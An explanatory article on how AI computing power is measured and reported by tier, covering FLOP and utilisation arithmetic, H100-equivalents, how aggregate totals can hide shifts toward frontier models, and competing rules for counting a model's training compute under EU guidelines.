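# Reporting AI Compute by Tier, and How Aggregate Totals Can Mislead

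## What is counted: operations, chips and tiers

"Compute" is the usual word for the computing power behind artificial intelligence. Developers use it to train AI models, and finished models use more of it to answer each request. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips. Chips and arithmetic operations are easier to count than most other inputs to AI, such as data quality or researchers' skill, so companies, researchers and governments often describe the field with compute totals, like the number of operations that went into one model or the number of AI chips in the world.

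A total of this kind can combine the computing used for a modest chatbot, a failed experiment and the training of the most capable model yet built. To show how much goes to the most capable systems, the total must be split into tiers, which are groups of systems with similar capability or a similar score on some proxy for it.

### Operations and speed

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A FLOP count measures the amount of work done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

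Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a simple conversion from a chip's speed to the number of operations it performs. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so a single A100 running at that speed for a week would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Writers use both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either quantity, so the reader often has to work out from context which one they mean.

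A chip also has more than one peak speed, because it works faster on numbers that take up fewer bits. The H100, the Nvidia chip that others are commonly compared to, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. That is close enough to 10^15 for most purposes. On 8-bit numbers the peak is about twice as high.

### Utilisation, and one worked conversion

Training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data, for each other and for restarts after faults. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing infrastructure, defines a model's utilisation as the operations per second that the model's own computation uses, divided by the combined peak of all the chips.

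Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s that trains one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so the work done is:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The 40% is a reasonable assumption. Meta's engineers reported 38–43% for their training configurations in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with a fall from 43% to 41% when they went from about 8,000 chips to about 16,000. A cluster of 100,000 chips is about six times larger still. Other developers have reported much lower figures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish language models for legal text, gives medians of about 19–21% on H100s. At 20%, the imaginary cluster would produce 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in its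 90 days, half as much as at 40%, with the same chips and electricity connection.

At the high end, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 56% utilisation on 128 H100s. Its numbers also allow a check of the method on a real run. About 15,600 chip-hours at an observed 558 trillion FLOP/s come to roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the example above. A utilisation figure is hard to use without the peak it was measured against, because a different peak gives a different percentage. The same run scores 70% when measured against 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, an estimate of the best speed an H100 can reach in practice on the matrix multiplications that dominate training.

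Lost time can also lower the result. Meta's team logged 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training but still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If the imaginary cluster lost a tenth of its 90 days, and the 40% applied only to the time it was running, the result would drop to 2.8 × 10^26.

### Stocks and flows

The 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the example is a flow, the amount of computing done over a period. The cluster is a stock, the capacity that exists at a given date, and is measured in FLOP/s or numbers of chips. The stock limits the flow, but an idle chip counts towards the stock while adding nothing to the flow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, aims to count the chips that suppliers have delivered in its *AI Chip Sales* database, including some that are still waiting to be installed in a data centre.

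Readers can easily mistake the capacity added in each year or quarter for the total stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from May 2026, reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. These figures are compatible because the first compares totals and the second compares additions. Epoch AI later estimated that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The stock can grow faster than additions for a while, as it did in 2025, because it still reflects a surge in 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold.

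### The H100-equivalent

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power when the chips differ in speed. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024 Nvidia sold about 139,000 of its slower H20 chips, while AMD sold about 34,000 of its MI300X chips. AMD sold about a quarter as many chips, but their combined computing power was more than twice as great.

The H100-equivalent expresses every chip as a multiple of one H100. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses 16-bit speed for chips that cannot work in 8-bit. A similar division puts an A100 at about 0.32 of an H100, an H20 at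 0.15 and an MI300X at 1.3. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, equate one H100 with roughly 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so each Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

The H100 was chosen for convenience. It was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a number of familiar chips means more to most people than a number of operations per second. The unit is based on 8-bit operations, which matters when converting back: the same hundred thousand H100-equivalents perform about 2 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit and about 10^20 in 16-bit, the figure in the worked conversion. The unit also relies on paper specifications that leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 shows how much that can matter, reporting that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute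 grew 2.6-fold.

### What the computing is for

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large and varied dataset. Post-training is any training after that, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or learning from people's ratings of the model's answers. Inference is running the finished model to compute replies to requests.

A single reply takes very little compute compared with a training run. But a popular service handles so many requests that its inference can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. "Training compute" usually excludes inference. It most often means only the final pre-training run, not earlier experiments or later post-training.

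### Three ways of drawing tiers

Models can be grouped into bands by **training compute**, the FLOP used to train them. The bands have to be wide because the range is enormous. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP up to 3.14 × 10^23 for the full model, and Google's PaLM at 2.5 × 10^24. The run in the worked conversion would be about a thousand times the full GPT-3, but smaller than xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Lawmakers have chosen round powers of ten as boundaries, such as the EU's 10^25.

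Such a band does not reflect how a developer used the compute. Training DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla took nearly the same amount, 5.46 × 10^23 and 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP respectively, but Gopher had four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text. Both models fall in the same compute tier, regardless of their capabilities.

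Evaluators can test models and group them into tiers by **measured capability**. This method comes closest to what most readers want to know. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. The order at the top therefore depends on what the test covers, and the scores don't show where one tier should end and the next begin.

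Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in the wording of a prompt can substantially change a model's test results, and that it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer can also choose tests that make its model look capable, or tests that make it look weak if a low score brings lighter duties.

**By hardware or cluster size.** A tier can also apply to the machine. Epoch AI ranks data centres by H100-equivalents. The largest on its list in September 2024 was Colossus 1, with 100,000, the same size as the cluster in the worked conversion. By mid-2026 the largest known site had about 700,000. A big cluster is visible before anyone has trained a model on it, which helps regulators. But its size shows only what someone could do with it, since the owner can train one very large model, train hundreds of small ones or serve customers. The user may also be another company.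 Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

### Why training compute became the stand-in

Training compute was the first of the three that regulators in the US and EU adopted as a sign of capability, mainly because of empirical findings called scaling laws. As developers train models with more compute, data and parameters, the models' "loss", the amount of error in their predictions, falls fairly smoothly and predictably. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, so a large training run is reasonable evidence of a capable model.

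The other reason is that a developer can calculate training compute before the run begins, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Because the run is expensive, the developer has every incentive to do so. Test results arrive only once there is a model to test, which matters a lot to a government that wants to know about a powerful system before its release. Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and a developer who cuts it to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

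Compute is a rough proxy for risk, as its defenders admit. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. The one between loss and capability is the weakest for drawing tiers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, where the smaller versions scored close to zero and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. They may well be right about the models, but their point is less helpful for drawing a tier boundary, since people who use a model for arithmetic usually care whether the answer is correct.

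Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, yet they recommend counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. That figure dates from 2024 and may no longer hold for models that go through long reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Better methods also let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year, so a tier that held the most capable models a few years ago may now hold fairly ordinary ones. Training compute works well for a first sorting of models, especially into tiers at least a factor of ten apart, but not for ranking them finely.

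### The question for a single total

The same compute total can result from different activities. Suppose a government learns that developers in its territory performed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of AI computing last quarter. One company may have trained a single model with not much less compute than Grok 4. A thousand laboratories may each have trained a model with about as much compute as GPT-3. Or developers may have trained nothing and used their chips only to answer customers' requests. A regulator would want to treat these three cases very differently.

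A total for a stock of chips has the same problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. Owners and users can differ. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, while much of what Google owns goes to outside customers and other parts of the company rather than to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. A single total leaves out at least two things: how much of the computing went to the most capable systems, and whether that share has changed since the last total came out.

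## The arithmetic: how a total hides a shift between tiers

National statistics offices have a standard way of working out how much each part of a total contributed to its growth. INSEE's *Contribution to GDP growth (national accounts)*, a definition published by France's statistics office, multiplies the growth of a component, such as investment, by that component's weight in GDP in the previous period. The same method works for compute. Call a tier's starting share of the total s and its growth factor g, so that g is 2 for a tier that doubles and 1 for a tier that stays the same. The growth factor of the total, G, is then:

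G = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

A tier that starts with a share s of total compute and grows by a factor of g ends with s × g times the original total. Adding these products across all tiers gives G, the new total as a multiple of the old one. Each tier's new share is s × g / G, so a tier gains share whenever it grows faster than the total.

A reader who knows only G can't work out each tier's growth factor, because many combinations of factors give the same G. A reader who also knows the starting shares can only set limits on each factor. If the total triples, a tier that began with 20% of it could have fallen to zero, or it could have grown as much as fifteenfold (3 / 0.2), in which case it would now make up the whole total.

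The formula also needs the same unit at both dates. If a statistician measured H100s by their 16-bit speed one year and their 8-bit speed the next, reported compute would double even if the number of chips stayed the same. INSEE notes that contributions no longer add up exactly in quarterly accounts that use chain-linked volumes, which remove price changes from the figures. FLOP contributions don't have this problem because operations have no prices.

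The three worked examples that follow are illustrations with invented numbers.

### A flat total

Suppose a country has 100 units of AI computing capacity. Developers of the most capable models use 20 units, developers of mid-level models use 30 and everyone else uses 50. A year later the split is 40, 30 and 30.

| Tier | Units at start | Units at end | Growth factor | Starting share × growth factor |
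|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Bottom | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A government that published only the total would report no growth at all in a year when the top tier doubled.

Employment figures are a real example of large movements that nearly cancel. *Business employment dynamics* (Butani, Clayton and colleagues, 2006) describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks down the change in the number of jobs. In the last quarter of 2004, workplaces that opened or expanded added 8.1 million jobs, while those that closed or shrank cut 7.2 million. The net gain was 869,000 jobs, about a ninth of the number added.

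The world's total AI compute is unlikely to stay exactly flat while the stock of AI chips is growing so quickly. A flat total is more plausible for a single company, or for a region that has run out of electricity connections for new data centres.

### A growing total

Suppose the top tier starts with a 20% share and grows fourfold in a year, while the total triples. If the starting total is 1, the top tier grows from 0.2 to 0.8 and the total grows to 3. The other tiers together therefore grow from 0.8 to 2.2, a factor of 2.75. The top tier's share rises from 20% to about 27%.

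The total's growth factor of 3 is much closer to 2.75 than to 4 because the ordinary systems have four times the weight. When the top tier is small, the total's growth mostly reflects what happened outside it. A top tier with a 2% share could double and add only 2% to the total. An estimate of the total can easily be wrong by more than that. Assuming 43% utilisation instead of 38%, the two ends of the range that Meta's engineers reported, raises a FLOP estimate by 13%.

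Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) runs the same rates forward over several years, starting from a 20% share for Anthropic and OpenAI together, which is at the upper end of its estimate for the end of 2025. It calls the exercise naïve. The two companies' share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Applying the formula one year at a time also gives the growth of everyone else:

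| Year | Top tier's share at start of year | Growth factor, top tier | Growth factor, total | Growth factor, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 27% | 4 | 3 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 36% | 4 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 47% | 4 | 3 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 63% | 4 | 3 | 1.28 |

An annual report would show total compute tripling in each of the five years. Over the same period, annual growth outside the top tier would slow from almost a tripling to 28%. These rates could not continue for a sixth year, because the top tier would need more compute than the whole world had. Epoch AI concludes that by then either the leading developers would have to slow down or the industry would have to build capacity much faster.

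The table gives correct totals only because it updates the shares every year. Statistics Canada's *Contributions to percent change* warns that its own version of the calculation applies to a single period and shouldn't be used to analyse growth from one period to the next. Here, an analyst who still used the original 20% share in year five would calculate that the total had grown 1.8-fold, when it had tripled.

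### One large run and many smaller ones

The formula applies to flows as well as stocks. Suppose that in one year developers complete one training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, and twenty runs of 10^25 FLOP each, for a total of 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The next year they complete one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and forty of 10^25, for a total of 9 × 10^26. The total rises by 29%, while the number of second-tier models produced per year doubles.

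The total would have risen by the same 29% if developers had again completed twenty smaller runs and the largest run had grown from 5 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26. The forty smaller runs would alarm a government worried about how many companies can build a fairly capable model, while a government worried about the most capable model in existence would care far more about the larger top run.

Counting models instead of FLOP would not solve this, so a reader needs both the number of models in each tier and the compute they used. In the version with forty smaller runs, the largest model is one of 41 but uses 56% of the compute. Jobs are similarly uneven across US workplaces. Butani and colleagues report that in early 2004 about 60% of workplaces had fewer than five employees but held only 7% of the jobs, while the 0.1% with at least 1,000 employees held 11%.

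### Chips have no tier of their own

A finished training run stays in one compute tier, but the same chips can be used for runs in different tiers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of the part cloud companies could play in regulating AI, describes a customer's access to a cluster as a "compute budget", which is the cluster's speed multiplied by the time the customer has it. A customer with 90 days on the cluster from the worked conversion could use it for one training run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty-one runs of 10^25 FLOP, or no training at all.

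Some companies build their data centres for this flexibility. Microsoft (2025) told investors that it was building a "fungible fleet" for pre-training, post-training, inference and generating synthetic data (data that AI models produce for training other models). It also uses the fleet for recommendation engines, databases and video streaming, which have little to do with frontier AI.

Chips can change users too, as they did at Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic would take all the capacity there, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and that this would benefit paying Claude subscribers. Until then xAI, now part of SpaceX, had relied mainly on Colossus 1 and its sister site for its own compute. The agreement didn't change the world's stock of chips or who owned these ones. But in a table of compute by user, it would move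 about 300,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count, from xAI to Anthropic.

Companies can reassign chips only within limits. On a later earnings call, Microsoft said it would begin using Maia 200, a chip of its own design, for inference and for generating synthetic data. Even a chip with a narrow job can be hard to place in a tier. If it generates synthetic data for the company's most capable model, an accountant could reasonably count that work as inference or as part of training the model.

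A statement that puts chips in a tier therefore has to describe either what they did over a period or what they could do. "Last quarter, 40% of this cluster's operations went to training models above 10^26 FLOP" describes use, and checking it requires records of the jobs that ran. "This cluster could complete a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days" describes potential, and checking it requires only a hardware list and an assumed utilisation.

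Heim and colleagues similarly distinguish a theoretical budget, which a cloud company can calculate from its billing records, from an empirical one, which is measured from the running hardware. The theoretical budget is much easier to obtain, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions. They estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. At the 10^15 FLOP/s per chip used in the worked conversion, about 38,000 would be enough under the same conditions.

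### When a total is the right figure

For some purposes, the tier of the computing doesn't matter. A grid operator has to supply the same electricity whether a data centre is training the world's best model or recommending videos. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that electricity demand from data centres grew by 17% in 2025, and from AI-focused centres by 50%. The 17% is the right figure for judging how much more power data centres needed worldwide.

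If other data centres used at least as much electricity as the year before, the formula puts the AI-focused ones' starting share at no more than about 34% of the total (0.17 / 0.50). A larger share growing at 50% would have raised the total by more than 17%.

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the capital expenditure of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025, with a further 75% increase expected in 2026. A lender or a maker of electrical transformers can likewise use that total without knowing anything about the models.

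A total also sets an upper bound. Heim and colleagues point out that no single job can have used more compute than the customer used across all its jobs. If all the developers in a country together performed 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, none of them carried out a whole run of 10^26 FLOP there within that year. The bound would miss a run that started the year before, or one that a developer carried out partly abroad. Developers could exploit this by training part of a model with one cloud company and then moving to another, so Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the amount. Providers could then identify a customer working fast enough to reach a threshold before it had used the full amount with any one of them.

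### How tiers can mislead

Dividing a total into tiers can introduce new errors, some of them from putting jobs in the wrong tier. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used technical data from the machines to identify AI jobs on a research cluster with 95% accuracy, but they warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 jobs are frontier training runs and that a classifier is wrong about 5% of jobs of every kind. It would correctly flag 19 of the 20 frontier runs but also wrongly flag 49 of the other 980 jobs. The report would then list 68 frontier runs, more than three times the true number. Classifying jobs in commercial data centres may be harder still, because the classifiers were tested mostly on jobs the researchers ran themselves, on a small range of hardware.

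A counting rule can change the tier of a model close to a boundary. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that there was no standard method of measuring training compute, and that fine-tuning, usually a small addition, had in one case used about 14% as much compute as pre-training. With that much fine-tuning, a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would fall below the EU's 10^25 line if only pre-training counted, and just above it if both did. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method matters little when the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That is fair for a new model far above the line, but less convincing for the twenty runs of 10^25 FLOP in the earlier illustration, which could all drop out of their tier after a slight change in the rules.

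The boundary between tiers can also change what a report appears to show. In the illustration with forty smaller runs, a top tier that begins at 10^26 contains one model in both years, while one that begins at 10^25 grows from 21 models to 41. Both descriptions are accurate, and choosing a boundary is harder still if it moves as the largest runs grow.

Comparisons over time are also difficult because developers move between tiers. Labour statisticians have long had the same problem with small and large firms. Butani and colleagues cite an analysis of US data in which the smallest firms, those with one to four employees, gained more than 900,000 jobs when the analyst classed each firm by its size at the start of the quarter, but lost almost 200,000 when she used its size at the end.

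Their example is a firm that grows from 3 employees to 13. Classifying the firm by its starting size puts all ten new jobs in the group of firms with one to four employees, while classifying it by its average size, 8, puts them in the group with five to nine. The bureau's chosen method, dynamic sizing, divides the jobs among the size groups as the firm grows through them. It assigns one job to the smallest group, five to the next and four to the group with 10 to 19.

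The same choice arises for compute. Suppose a developer's yearly training compute grows from 0.4 × 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the boundary between two tiers of developers is 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Change in lower tier (10^26 FLOP) | Change in upper tier (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Class the developer by its first year | +2.0 | 0 |
| Class the developer by its second year | 0 | +2.0 |
| Dynamic-sizing | +0.6 | +1.4 |
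| Add up each tier separately in each year | −0.4 | +2.4 |

An analyst who applies the share-times-growth formula to tier totals is using the last rule. Under that rule, the upper tier can appear to grow and the lower tier to shrink even if no other developer's compute changes.

Developers that move back and forth between tiers make the distortion worse. Butani and colleagues give the example of an amusement park with 75 employees in summer and two or three in winter. If statisticians class it by its size at the start of each quarter, its spring hiring counts as growth among small firms and its autumn layoffs count as losses among larger ones, every year. A developer that trains a large model in one quarter and only serves customers in the next would distort quarterly figures for training compute in the same way. Dynamic sizing avoids this by assigning the rise and the later fall to the same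 groups. The bureau adopted it for its official figures but also makes the results of the other methods available to researchers.

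## Measurement methods: counting the compute behind one model

A table of compute by tier is built from estimates for individual models. The two common methods estimate compute from the chips or from the model itself, and their results often differ by tens of per cent. Rules about which work to include cause larger differences, because a developer does much more computing than the final run that produces a model.

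### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based method is the calculation already used for the cluster of 100,000 H100s. The formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is:

C = N × L × H × U

The training compute C is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changes partway through the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

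The European Commission works through the case of an image generator with about one billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. The Commission assumed a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation:

200,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Developers usually know their chip-hours well, since they pay for them. Utilisation is harder for an outsider to guess. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*) give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, so a guess at the wrong end would be off by a factor of three. The peak speed used in the estimate also has to match the run's number format.

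This method counts every operation on the developer's own chips, whatever the training technique, so it can't separate the compute used by each technique. If a chip trains one model while generating text with a second, its logs show a single utilisation figure for both jobs. The method also misses work done on other companies' hardware, such as generating the answers that a developer buys from a rival's model to use as training data.

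### Counting from the model

The parameter-based method needs only the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the forward pass, when a model with P parameters makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2P operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4P. Together, the two passes take about 6P operations per token.

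D counts a token each time the model is trained on it. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. That makes D about 10 trillion and the training compute about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, so P should include only the active ones. For example, a model that has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them on each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens requires 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all trillion parameters would give 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Developers may also freeze part of a model while they train the rest, and a frozen parameter requires about four operations per token instead of six.

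The Commission counts all operations equally, however many bits they use. Erben and colleagues recommend the same in their annex on measurement, but elsewhere they suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in about one bit. They derive the 0.16 from the energy each operation uses, so it is a reasonable guide to electricity use but a poor guide to the number of operations. A report that used it would understate BitNet's compute relative to other models'.

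A developer can apply the parameter-based method separately to each stage of training, but the method requires details of the model and its data that companies often keep secret. The 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls the method more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly favour the hardware-based method for regulators because it is simple, works for any technique and reveals less about the model.

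### Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter-based estimate is:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and reported 41% utilisation at about that scale. Assume, for illustration, that the run took 75 days, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical for large models. The hardware-based estimate is then:

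16,384 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.41 × 6,480,000 s ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The second answer is about 14% higher. Some of the gap is there because the simple formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same text. That work grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation for this model gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula falls about 6% short. The shortfall is small because Meta used texts of about 131,000 tokens for only around 5% of the training. It would be larger for a model trained mainly on long documents.

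The hardware-based figure has its own sources of error. If the chips did useful work for only 90% of the 75 days, it drops to 3.9 × 10^25. Each week added to or removed from the assumed run length changes the figure by about 9%.

The definition of utilisation matters too. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the compute per token from 6P to 8P, a third more. A utilisation figure includes this extra work if it is based on everything the chip did, rather than only on the model's own computation.

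Across 23 models for which developers had published enough information, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both estimates and regulators to average them. Their main text calls for the geometric mean, but the annex calls for the harmonic mean. The choice hardly matters when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, because the geometric mean is then 1.18 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.17 times. If the estimates differed by a factor of ten, the geometric mean would be 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean 1.8 times.

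Gaps much larger than 1.4 probably occur. The Commission's list of small models includes a language model with one billion parameters that used 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission estimates its compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, again assuming 50% utilisation. The parameter-based formula would give the same result only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list. More likely, the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or some of the hours went to other work. The Commission used this list to help justify its 10^23 FLOP threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. The threshold doesn't depend on this estimate, since the other seven range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

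### Which work to include

Both methods require deciding which computing to count. The Forum recommended narrow rules in 2024. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argued for a much broader count, on the principle that developers should include all the computing they use to develop a model. The Commission's guidelines and the study by Erben and colleagues fall between the two.

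| Work | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training of the released model | Count | Count | Count | Count, except work done only for safety |
| Generating synthetic data | No specific rule | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count unless the data is public | Count, unless others released it freely |
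| Training a teacher model | No specific rule | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Training a reward model | No specific rule | Leave out, unless the two models train each other | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded runs | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out if only people learned from them | Count |

**Post-training.** All four approaches count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that change the released model. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers aren't discouraged from doing it. The developer would have to justify each exemption. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques because many of them also make models more capable. The Commission counts safety training, which changes the model, but not safety tests.

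**Synthetic data.** The Commission requires developers to count rejected samples as well as the ones they keep. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Suppose the model generating the samples is as large as the one being trained. Each generated token takes a forward pass, or 2P, so generating ten samples for each one kept takes 20P per token kept, compared with 6P to train on that token once.

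Public data is exempt because a developer that collects text from the internet often can't tell which of it came from a model. But the exemption also seems to let a developer leave the compute used to generate its own data out of the count by publishing that data. Casper and colleagues anticipate a similar loophole for models. They would exempt open resources from other developers, but suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

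Erben and colleagues compare reusable synthetic data to a dataset written by people, which takes no compute to produce. They point to UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from 17 models, many of them closed, so outsiders could not add up the compute behind it. They also don't want to treat a company that makes its own synthetic data differently from one that buys it. They acknowledge that their recommendation is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, because one of its recitals names synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

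They do count the compute used to generate data that depends on the model's current state during training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

**Teacher models.** In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run the teacher during the student's training, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission also leaves out the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues include it, because much of the student's ability comes from that training.

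**Reward models** score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, so their quality affects what the model learns. The Commission excludes the compute used to train them, even when a developer builds one specifically for that model.

The Forum argues for excluding discarded runs because a discarded version contributes no information directly to the final model. Casper and colleagues reply that developers train and test repeatedly until they have a model they like, or train several and pick the best, so the failures are part of how they obtained the result. They also object to the Forum's exclusion of recomputed results, since the chips perform those operations and the developer chose that method to train the model.

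Counts can differ even more when a developer combines existing models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. By default, they would count only the compute for the largest model, 10^25 FLOP. The Commission includes the compute used to train existing weights that go into a new model, which would seem to give 10^26 FLOP.

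### One model in two tiers

The following example uses invented numbers, in units of 10^24 FLOP. A developer pre-trains a model, improves it with post-training and private synthetic data that could be reused for other models, and distils it from the developer's own larger model.

| Work | Compute | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
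| Post-training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private synthetic data | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Reward models | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |
| Discarded runs | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| Training the teacher | 20 | – | – | 20 |
| Total | 34.5 | 9 | 11 | 34.5 |

The EU's boundary is at 10 in these units. The model falls just below it under the recommendations of Erben and colleagues and just above it under the Commission's guidelines. Under the broad rule, the model is well above the boundary, mostly because of the teacher.

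The Commission also allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer whose true total was 11 could therefore report anything from about 8.5 to 15.7, provided the figure was its honest best estimate. The permitted error alone could put this model on either side of the threshold. The Forum was stricter and accepted simplifications only if together they changed the total by less than 5%.

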